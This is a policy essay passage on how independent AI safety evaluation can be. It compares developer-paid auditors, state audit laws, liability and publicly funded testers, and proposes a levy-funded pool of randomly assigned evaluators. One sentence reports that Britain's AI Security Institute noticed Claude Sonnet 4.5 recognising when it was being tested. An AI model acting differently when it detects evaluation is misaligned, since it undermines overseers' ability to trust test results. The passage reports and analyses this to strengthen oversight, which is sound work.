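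A developer's choice of evaluator matters even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators each have an independent 20 per cent chance of overlooking a serious problem. A developer that picked one at random would have a 20 per cent chance of a clean report, but one that could tell in advance which evaluators would overlook the problem would have a 67 per cent chance, because that is how likely it is that at least one of the five overlooks it. Developers cannot see reports before they commission them, but they can learn evaluators' reputations.

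State laws can require an audit without solving this problem. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has chosen to keep a registry of AI auditors. A legal duty prevents a company from quietly dropping its evaluator, and a registry lets the public see who does the work and complain about those who do it badly. But in most audit systems the company still hires and pays the auditor. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million in 2000 for checking its accounts and $27 million for other services. Congress responded by creating a board that registers and inspects the auditors of listed companies, and charges those companies a compulsory fee to fund it. An AI registry without inspections would copy only the registration, which is the easier part.

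Under liability, a court judges the developer after the harm has happened. This gives the developer a reason to look for problems that no auditor would think of. But Shavell pointed out that a company cannot pay for damage greater than its assets, and the catastrophes Amodei describes would cause more damage than any developer could pay for.

Publicly funded testers come closest to the independence of an air-accident investigator. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, so it has no fee to lose by reporting bad news. It was among the outside bodies that noticed how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested. But it relies on developers to let it test models before release, and it cannot block a release.

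| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | METR's donors; commercial firms normally charge the developer | The developer | The developer |
| White House accord | The company, by implication | The company | The company, which a board committee oversees |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Normally the developer | Normally the developer | Normally nobody else, since an audit ends in a report |
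| California's auditor registry | Normally the auditor's client | Normally the client | Nobody, through the registry itself |
| Liability | The developer or its insurer, after the harm | Each side hires experts and the court decides | A judge, though seldom in advance |
| Publicly funded testing | Taxpayers | The government | Nobody in Britain or the United States; the Commission in the EU |

The first two columns are easier to change than the third. The system that worked in Gujarat, with a central fund and randomly assigned auditors, could work for AI too, and developers could pay for it through a levy. A levy of 0.1 per cent on a company with revenue of 50 billion dollars would raise 50 million a year, enough for a hundred evaluators at half a million dollars each. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them work for the developers or used to, so a public body would need time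 to recruit.

The third column requires a law. INPO's criticism of Peach Bottom had little effect until the government closed the plant, and nobody in the United States can yet close an AI developer in this way. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as slow. Anthropic's policy proposals of the same name would give the government a similar power, letting it intervene when a company deploys a dangerous system. The company could still build that system and use it internally, where much of the acceleration that worries Amodei takes place.
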